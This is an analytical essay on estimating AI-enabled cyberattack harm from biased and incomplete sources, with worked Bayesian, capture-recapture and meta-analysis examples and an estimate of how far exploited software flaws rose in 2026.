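Suppose a security company announces that an AI agent broke into a bank. Before the announcement, an analyst thought there was a 20% chance of this, or odds of 1 to 4. The company would publish such a claim 60% of the time if it were true. But it sells protection against AI attacks and might mistake an ordinary script for an agent, so it would also publish 20% of the time if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability to 43%. If the company also released indicators of compromise that outsiders could check, it would be much less likely to publish a false claim. If that chance fell to 5%, the likelihood ratio would be 12 and the probability 75%.

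Some impressive figures have a ratio close to 1. Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. But fake exploits written with AI have become common, and many of the collections that the team rejects contain no exploit code. The count would have grown whether or not attacks did, so it is weak evidence about attacks.

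The same formula applies when a source doesn't report something. Of the 61 flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoy machines in the first half of 2026, CISA's list included only 12, or 20%. So if attackers are using a flaw of this kind, there is about an 80% chance that CISA's list omits it. If nobody is using the flaw, the chance is close to 100%. The ratio of the two chances is 0.8, so an analyst who began at 50% should go down only to 44% when the list omits the flaw. If CISA listed 95% of such flaws, an omission would bring the probability down to 5%.

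A flaw that is missing from an official list may still be under attack. OpenEMR is free software for patients' records, used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting flaws in it on 9 November, a day after VulnCheck published the first batch. Over the next 23 days, VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which were on CISA's list as of 4 December.

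Slowness weakens silence further. If a source eventually reports a share c of real cases, and a share r of those within the time that has passed, then

P(silence if true) = 1 − c × r

Suppose an agency eventually reports 60% of real cases, but only a fifth of those within a month. If a claim is true, there is an 88% chance that the agency won't have reported it after a month. An analyst who initially thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should therefore lower that estimate only to 47% if there is no report by then. If there were still no report after all the agency's reports had arrived, the estimate should be 29%.

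### Count a shared origin once

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when the reports are independent. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% probability and a company's report has a likelihood ratio of 5. The probability rises to 36%. If two newspapers then repeat the report and the analyst treats all three as independent, the ratio becomes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and the probability rises to 93%, although the newspapers added no evidence.

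For each later report, the analyst should ask how much likelier it is if the claim is true, given that the first report exists:

extra ratio = P(second report if true, given the first) / P(second report if false, given the first)

A newspaper that only copies an earlier report will publish whether or not the break-in happened, so its extra likelihood ratio is 1. If a reporter reached the bank and an employee confirmed the break-in, the extra ratio might be 3, which would raise the probability from 36% to 63%.

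Some reports on exploited software flaws rely on the same data. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) and The Next Web both give reassuring figures for the first half of 2026, but both take them from VulnCheck. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, merges several catalogues, including VulnCheck's and CISA's, so its total cannot confirm either catalogue's figures. The remedy is to trace each figure to whoever made the observation and group the reports that share a source.

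### Correct for disclosure lag

If past periods show how quickly reports come in, an analyst can adjust recent counts for the reports still to arrive:

corrected count = recorded count / share normally reported by that age

Suppose that at the end of December a database holds 120 incidents for January to March and 60 for July to September. In earlier years, it received 80% of a quarter's incidents within nine months of the quarter's end and 40% within three. Dividing 120 by 0.8 and 60 by 0.4 gives 150 incidents for each quarter, so the apparent halving was due to late reports.

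The correction overestimates the total if reporting speeds up. The median gap between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation has fallen from 120 days to 80. If the gaps follow an exponential curve, the share of cases that appear within 90 days has risen from 41% to 54%. An analyst who recorded 200 cases after 90 days and divided by the old share would estimate 493 in total, a third more than the 369 that the new share gives. Mengesha and colleagues avoid guessing the share, because their software leaves out the latest three months by default. That is safer, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what happened last month.

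### Estimate unseen cases from two lists

Two incomplete lists can reveal roughly how many cases both of them missed. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should equal the first list's share of all cases. With n₁ and n₂ cases on the lists and m on both,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one list has 200 cases, the other has 150, and 60 are on both, the estimate of N is 500. Together the lists contain 290 different cases, so about 210 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, N could be anywhere from about 420 to 580.

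When two lists are compiled from the same news, the formula underestimates the total number of cases. Suppose there are 500 cases and the first list has 200. The second list has 100 cases found independently, 40 of which are on the first list, plus another 50 copied from the first list. The second list now has 150 cases and the overlap is 90, so the formula gives 200 × 150 ÷ 90, or about 333, which is a third too low. An estimate based on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would probably be too low for the same reason, since Mengesha and colleagues think the two lists' news sources overlap substantially.

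When two lists tend to cover different kinds of flaws, the estimate comes out too high. CISA added 146 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, according to the monthly counts in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). If these include all 12 of the CISA flaws that VulnCheck's decoys also detected attacks on, the formula gives 61 × 146 / 12, or about 740 exploited flaws, compared with the 495 that VulnCheck knew of. But decoys mostly catch attacks on machines exposed to the internet. Zero Day Clock notes that another decoy network has recorded attacks on 45% of the exploited flaws in network devices, but on only 2% of those in operating systems and none in Apple's products. CISA's list has many flaws in Microsoft and Apple software, so the overlap is smaller than it would be by chance, and 740 is probably too high. With only 12 shared flaws, the estimate could also be off by several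 hundred in either direction.

### Pool studies and experts

Once the sources answer the same question, an analyst can combine what remains. Ordinary meta-analysis gives more weight to studies with less random error, which rewards large studies even if they are badly biased. Turner and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, have assessors estimate each study's bias and how unsure they are about it. If a study's result is y, its standard error s, its estimated bias b, and the uncertainty about that bias t, then

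weight = 1 / (s² + t²)

pooled result = sum of weight × (y − b) / sum of weights

Suppose one study finds that AI was involved in 10% of fraud losses, with a standard error of 1 point, and another finds 20%, with a standard error of 4. Assessors think the first is 4 points too low because victims seldom recognise AI, and the second is 5 points too high because it sampled a security vendor's customers. Each correction could be wrong by about 3 points. Pooling the corrected estimates gives 14%, with a 95% range of 9 to 20%. Ordinary meta-analysis, without these corrections, would give 11% and a far too narrow range of 9 to 13%.

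Where studies are missing, analysts turn to experts. The simplest method is to average their answers. In Roger Cooke's method, analysts first test the experts on questions with known answers, which the experts answer with ranges. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they said they would. Suppose three experts put AI's share of an increase in fraud at 10%, 20% and 60%. The plain average is 30%. If their test results give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted average is 18%.

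Colson and Cooke (2017) compared tested weights with plain averaging in 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to check the results. Tested weights did better in 26 of the 33 on a score that combines accuracy with precision. Plain averages were better calibrated, but they were so imprecise that they scored worse overall. Cooke had an obvious interest in the result, though the comparison used questions with known answers. Bias-adjusted meta-analysis is harder to check this way because researchers seldom learn the true answer to the question they are studying.

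For AI harm, a simple average of the experts' estimates is a sensible default. Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions is worth the effort if they can answer ten or more relevant ones, such as how many security flaws CISA will list next month. Neither method helps much if all the experts formed their views from the same Anthropic report.

### Bayesian networks

Analysts who want to combine all of this in one model could use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when AI's contribution to hacking becomes intolerable, with phishing as the case study.

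In a small network with invented numbers, there is a 70% chance that a criminal has a model that writes expert messages. An employee falls for the message 30% of the time if the criminal has the model and 10% of the time otherwise. The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 24%. We can also use the network to reason from the outcome to its cause. If an employee did fall for the message, the chance that the criminal had the model rises from 70% to 0.21 / 0.24, or 88%.

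Experts can estimate quantities that nobody has measured. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each opinion as if it came from a small imaginary sample. Suppose an expert's guess of 30% counts as 20 attempts, 6 of them successful. If a field study then finds 10 successes in 100 attempts, the combined estimate is 16 / 120, or about 13%. The expert's guess affects the estimate less as more data are collected.

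Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks often reduce events to success or failure and need ongoing revision. They also note that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, experts disagree about how serious the threats are, and industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand. They recommend countering such exaggeration by using many different sources, but this works only if the sources are independent. They also accept that statistical models cannot determine how much risk society should tolerate.

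The method is also hard to test. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network would have predicted events such as the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic is the only original source for that campaign, and Jackson and colleagues repeat its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work without qualification in their introduction. If a network takes its numbers from Anthropic's reports, predicting another Anthropic report is a very weak test. For now, the method is most useful for showing which missing number matters most.

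### Did attacks on software flaws rise in 2026?

No source counts attacks worldwide, so the practical question is whether attackers exploited more different flaws in 2026 than in 2025.

VulnCheck counted 884 exploited flaws in 2025, and its count for 2026 is close to 1,400. The increase looks like a doubling only if you replace the 2025 count with an estimate of fewer than 700, which comes from applying the 1.4% exploitation rate to the flaws published that year.

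The table scales the 2025 figures to the same number of months where necessary.

| List | 2025, same length of time | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, January to June | 442 | 495 | 1.12 |
| VulnCheck, to 13 November | 768 | 1,363 | 1.78 |
| CISA, to 27 November | 224 | 324 | 1.45 |
| Google, January to August | 85 | 141 | 1.67 |
| Zero Day Clock, January to August | 568 | 674 | 1.19 |

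Every ratio is above 1, but the five rows are not independent evidence. Zero Day Clock merges the other catalogues, and VulnCheck appears twice, which leaves three publishers. Those three may also learn of some attacks from each other.

VulnCheck's total looks inflated. The merged catalogues gained about 84 flaws a month up to August. To reach 1,363 by mid-November, VulnCheck would have had to add roughly 280 a month after that, more than three times as many. CISA's monthly additions rose by only about two-thirds. If VulnCheck's had risen by the same proportion, its total would have been about 1,010, so 1,363 may be 35% too high for a comparison with 2025. VulnCheck may have widened its search. It automatically adds any flaw it sees attackers use against its decoys, so more decoys would mean more entries even if attackers did nothing new.

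CISA's and Google's counts may also have grown because people noticed attacks sooner. If earlier detection caused the whole 40-day drop in the median gap, CISA's list would have gained about 40 days of cases, or 12%. Part of the drop probably came from attackers moving faster, which is a real change, so a 10% correction seems reasonable for both lists.

Dividing the three ratios by 1.35 for VulnCheck and 1.1 for the others gives 1.32, 1.51 and 1.31. Their geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is 1.38, a rise of 38%. Without corrections the rise would be 62%, and with corrections twice as large it would be 20%. Allowing for chance as well widens the range to roughly 15 to 65%. This assumes that the part of the year each list covers is typical of the whole year, and that the three lists deserve equal weight.

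*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tests its combined index of AI incidents by leaving out one source at a time, and the same test works here. Leaving out CISA, Google and VulnCheck in turn gives central estimates between 31% and 41%, so no single list determines the result. The test would not detect an error that affected all three lists. A rise is still very likely, with a probability of perhaps 95%.

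An increase in exploited flaws doesn't necessarily mean more damage. KBY Technologies found that CISA had marked 28 of the flaws added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 as used in ransomware campaigns, compared with 29 in the same months of 2025. CISA may still mark some of the newer entries, but so far the list does not show a growing ransomware problem.

### How much of the rise was due to AI?

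The uplift depends on how much exploitation would have grown without further progress in AI. Exploited flaws in the merged catalogues increased from 479 in 2021 to 852 in 2025, an average of 15% a year, but fell slightly in 2025. Without further progress in AI, growth in 2026 could therefore plausibly be anywhere from zero to 15%.

AI's share of the remaining increase is largely a guess, because there is little direct evidence and it conflicts. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck knew of 53 more exploited flaws than in an average half of 2025, and 14 of the flaws exploited in that period were found through AI-assisted searches. Those 14 account for about a quarter of the increase if nobody would have found and attacked them otherwise. Undisclosed use of AI would raise the share. But if attackers were using AI to discover flaws before anyone else, more flaws should be exploited on or before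 the day they are published. According to Poireault, such cases fell from 29% of exploited flaws in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026, which works out at a drop from an average of 128 per half-year to about 116.

Greig reports that Google's analysts attribute the growth in exploitation to attackers quickly turning published, high-risk flaws into attacks, but consider AI's part in this only "possible". Most of the increase on CISA's list came after July, when better models were available. AI could explain that timing, but so could a change in how CISA selects flaws. The surge in published flaws, which gives attackers more to choose from, also has causes other than AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing backlogs and a growing supply of software.

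The table assumes that AI caused between 20% and 80% of whatever the earlier trend cannot explain.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in exploited flaws | 15% | 38% | 65% |
| Growth expected without new AI | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| Unexplained rise, in points | 0 | 30 | 65 |
| AI's assumed share of it | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Rise due to AI, in points | 0 | 15 | 52 |
| The same in flaws a year | 0 | about 130 | about 460 |

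Attackers therefore exploited about 15 to 65% more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and AI added 0 to about 50 percentage points of that increase, with 15 as a middle guess. The top of the AI range is unlikely because it requires three high assumptions to hold at once. The estimate of the total increase is based on data, but the estimate of AI's share depends mostly on the assumed 20 to 80%.

Mengesha and colleagues would probably decline to give the second range. They abstain when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100, and they found AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies impossible to classify. Abstaining is the right policy for a public statistic, but an insurer setting a price needs a number. An estimate of 15 points with a wide margin is better than ignoring AI or attributing the whole rise to it.

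As with fraud, an analyst would learn more about AI involvement from an audit of a random sample than from another list, but would still need a comparison to estimate uplift.

### Name the source that will settle a forecast

People who bet on AI harm can agree about the facts and still dispute who won, because the winner can depend on which source they use. Suppose two forecasters had bet in January, without choosing a source, on whether exploited flaws would rise by at least 50% in 2026. By mid-November, VulnCheck's count had already risen by 54%. CISA was adding about one flaw a day, which would bring its 2026 total to around 358, 46% more than the 245 it added in 2025. At their January-to-August pace, the merged catalogues would rise by about 19%.

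A forecasting question should name the publisher, the exact count and the day on which to read it. "Will AI-powered attacks increase in 2027?" is too vague to settle, but "Will CISA add more than 400 flaws to its list between 1 January and 31 December 2027, according to the file on its website on 15 January 2028?" leaves little room for dispute. The question also needs a rule for what happens if CISA changes its criteria or stops publishing, and both forecasters should save a copy of the file. It helps if the source has no financial incentive to sound alarming, and if it published the same kind of count for several years before the bet.

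This is precise, but CISA's list doesn't measure losses or AI involvement. Forecasters who care about those should write separate questions about them, and lower their probabilities to allow for harm that the chosen source never records. They should also set the date for checking the source late enough to include delayed reports.

### Act before the harm is confirmed

A source that is ideal for settling a bet can be far too slow for making a decision. According to Cornelißen, the security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which exploit code was publicly available began within 48 hours of the code's release. A clinic running OpenEMR that waited for CISA to list the flaws would have been exposed for at least 25 days. CISA's own June directive tells federal agencies to consider three things besides its list, including whether the system is reachable from the internet, and to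 fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

Whether to wait depends on the cost of delay. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, T the months until good data arrive, c the monthly cost of a precaution, and d the monthly loss it would prevent if the threat is real. Let K be any one-off cost that is impossible to recover. If the threat is real, the organisation will have to pay K sooner or later, so acting early wastes it only when the threat is false. Acting now is better if

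p × d × T > c × T + (1 − p) × K

Suppose a hospital can patch faster for £8,000 a month, which would prevent £40,000 a month in losses if the threat is real. With no one-off cost, it should act as soon as p, the probability that the threat is real, exceeds 20%. If p is 50% and the data will take eight months to arrive, waiting has an expected cost of £160,000, while patching faster costs £64,000. If the hospital first had to spend £200,000 replacing equipment, the 50% chance of wasting that money would raise the expected cost of acting now to £164,000, and waiting would be slightly better.

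Early warnings justify cheap, reversible steps, such as patching, extra monitoring and backups, even when the warnings are far too uncertain to support a published estimate of harm. A ban or an expensive rebuild should usually wait for better evidence, unless the possible loss is very large or irreversible. In those cases, the data may arrive only after the damage, so an organisation that insists on confirmed harm before acting is in effect accepting that damage.
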